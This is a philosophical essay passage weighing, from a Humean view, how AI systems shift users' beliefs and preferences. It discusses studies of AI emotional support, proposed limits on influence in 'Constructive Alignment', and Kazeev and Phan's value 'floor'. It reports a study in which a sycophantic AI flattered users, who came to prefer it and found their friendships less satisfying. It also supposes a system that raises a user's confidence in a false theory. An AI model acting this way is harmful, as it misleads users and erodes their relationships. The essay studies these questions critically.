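Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about a recent emotional experience with an AI model or with another person. They then randomly assigned each participant to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Among the 944 people in the final analysis, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever they had chosen at first. In a separate study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when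 the conversations became personal.

This doesn't show that the AI led anyone into error. Before the conversations, participants expected humans to be more supportive than AI, though also more judgmental. If some of them had underestimated the AI, talking to it corrected a false belief, and their new preference was better informed than their old one. Shi and colleagues asked about these beliefs again afterwards, so they can tell whether people's beliefs changed along with their preferences, but not whether the new beliefs were true. After five pleasant minutes, for example, a person might wrongly conclude that the AI would also help her through a divorce.

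Sycophancy makes this kind of mistake more likely. In a three-week experiment, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of several AI styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

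Someone who talks to an AI because she wants to feel understood, and does feel understood, has got what she wanted. But if she takes the feeling as evidence that the AI has understood her problem, when it would have agreed with whatever she said, she is making a factual error. If she also wants close friendships and doesn't realise that the AI is making her friends seem tiresome, she is making an instrumental error. But if her desire for friends fades while she fully understands what is happening, she is making no mistake by her present desires, even though her friends may miss her and she might once have been horrified at the prospect.

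To separate these cases, researchers have to measure both beliefs and preferences while they vary what the system does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a model sought or avoided a relationship with the user, and tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. This design can show how much the system changed those preferences. To find out whether the change rests on error, researchers would also need to ask participants what they believe about the model and check whether they would feel differently if someone corrected any mistaken beliefs.

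### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far a system may change its users. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' work, it represents a person's beliefs and preferences separately, which allows it to include a constraint called epistemic integrity. For any belief that helps shape what a person wants, the expected error after the system acts must be no greater than the error before, where error is some measure of how far the belief is from the truth.

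Suppose a system raises Bob's confidence in a false theory from 0.1 to 0.9. One common measure of error is the square of the distance from the truth, which here rises from 0.01 to 0.81, so the system has broken the constraint. It would not have done so if it had only made him enjoy stories he knew to be false. The constraint covers factual error, not moral disagreement. If a system gives a man accurate information about farming and he comes to care about animals, it has done nothing wrong by this standard, even if his family think he now cares about the wrong things. Exaggerating the facts to persuade him would break the constraint, even if many people would welcome the change.

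This constraint is close to the line a Humean would draw, but not quite the same. It would let Nate's friends keep quiet about his surprise party, because their silence makes his false belief no worse. But if he started to suspect something, it would forbid them to tell him that nobody was coming. That is too strict for a Humean, since the lie would get him an evening he would love. In other cases the constraint is too lenient. A system that never mentions the cost of a treatment adds no error to what the patient believes, but it may leave her ignorant of something that would change her mind.

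Preferences can also change without any loss of accuracy, so *Constructive Alignment* adds a limit on all influence. It compares what the person wants at each moment with what she would have wanted under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap must never exceed a fixed maximum, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget. Suppose a man's interest in seeing his friends would have stayed at 7 out of 10, but a system lowers it by 0.1 a day. After ten days the gap is only 1, but the daily gaps add up to 5.5, which would exceed a budget of 5.

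The fixed maximum in *Constructive Alignment* limits only the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. If the maximum were 0.5, the system could lower the man's interest to 6.5 on the first day and keep it there for all ten days without exceeding the budget of 5. The limit also applies regardless of how the change came about, so an honest argument and a trick count the same if they move the man equally far. That may be prudent when nobody can tell which the system used. But a Humean has to justify the limit by what people want, for instance that most of us would not like a machine to remake our tastes, and not by saying that every large change is an error.

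Another proposed constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret what happened when she looks back at the end. The satisfied eater of fast food easily meets this requirement. If we judge a change by the preferences it produced, we can detect a system that changes people in ways they regret, but not one that makes them glad to have changed.

### Informed prejudice

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve discrimination or violence. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant how to choose his tenants. Answer A suggests checking references and income, answer B helps him turn away members of an ethnic minority, and a rater chooses B.

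If the rater chose it because she thinks that members of this minority rarely pay their rent, her choice may be a factual error. We can show her the payment records and see whether she switches to A. She may find another excuse, like the smoker who would smoke whatever he believed. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites research showing that people judge claims to be more probable when they suit their ideology. A false belief can therefore result from prejudice rather than cause it, and correcting the belief then won't change the choice. If the rater's choice doesn't depend on false beliefs, she takes effective means to her ends and she has no conflicting desires, a Humean can't find an error in her choice, any more than in Caligula's.

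Kazeev and Phan argue that developers should not align AI with people's combined preferences. They point out that hundreds of millions of people hold views that the major AI companies publicly reject, for example about same-sex relationships or caste. A system that faithfully reproduced the world's preferences would reproduce those views too. They want developers to train AI to be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Above this "floor", systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements about values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

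Some of their examples are less of a problem for a Humean than they seem. They report that roughly 30 per cent of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly. This is at least partly a belief about means. If a father wants his son to grow up healthy and hitting him makes this less likely, the father is mistaken by his own standards. But a dislike of same-sex couples need not rest on any belief about means, so the Humean may have nothing to correct.

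The proposed floor probably does no better with such a preference. Answer B may be accurate and honest, and it is competent because Kazeev and Phan measure competence by the user's own goal. The rule of law excludes B where discrimination is illegal, but the floor seems to allow B where the law permits or requires discrimination. They take the rule of law to mean chiefly that authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, and they say that unjust statutes are a separate problem. They allow systems to adapt to a value if it respects the floor and no external benchmark shows one side to be correct, and they say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark. Systems would then seem to be allowed to adapt to an informed preference about gender roles, which is plainly not what Kazeev and Phan want.

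The difficulty comes from how they defend the floor. They respond to the objection that it only reflects Western culture by saying that each part is judged against something other than preference. Accuracy, for instance, is judged against reality, and competence against results. They add that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed, which gives the floor "an objectivity of means, not of ends". A Humean can accept nearly all of this. But a standard for means gives no grounds for condemning an end that someone pursues efficiently. To exclude answer B everywhere, they would have to add a standard for ends, such as equal treatment, and explain why it has authority.

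As with Caligula, a subjectivist can explain the objection to B without claiming that the rater is mistaken. The people the landlord turns away want somewhere to live. Many others care about them, or don't want to live in a society that treats people this way. All of them have reasons to want the assistant to refuse. The view that value depends on desire doesn't imply that either developers or the landlord should do what most raters prefer.

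The developer may also be making a mistake. If his company wants its products to treat people equally, and he trains a model on ratings like this one because he thinks they will serve that aim, he has misjudged his means. If he knows that they won't, and believes he must exclude them to achieve the aim, but uses them anyway, he commits a means-end failure. A Humean can therefore criticize companies that publicly condemn prejudice and then train on it, but this criticism doesn't apply to a developer who shares the rater's prejudice.

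Kazeev and Phan could reply that the subjectivist makes the objection to B depend on who happens to care. If the minority were small and nobody else minded, fewer people would have a reason to object, but the treatment would be no less wrong. The subjectivist can answer that each person turned away would have as strong a reason as before, and that the number of people who object affects who wins but not what any of them has reason to do. This answer is fairly good as long as the victims object, but much weaker if they have come to accept their position. Someone brought up to believe that she belongs to a lower caste may not want to marry or live outside it. Usually she will have false beliefs about herself, or will never have been able to imagine another life, and the subjectivist can appeal to what she would want if that were corrected. If neither is true of her, and no later desire of hers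 will be frustrated, only outsiders' desires can support an objection. An objectivist will say that the system wrongs her whether or not anyone minds, and a Humean has to deny this.
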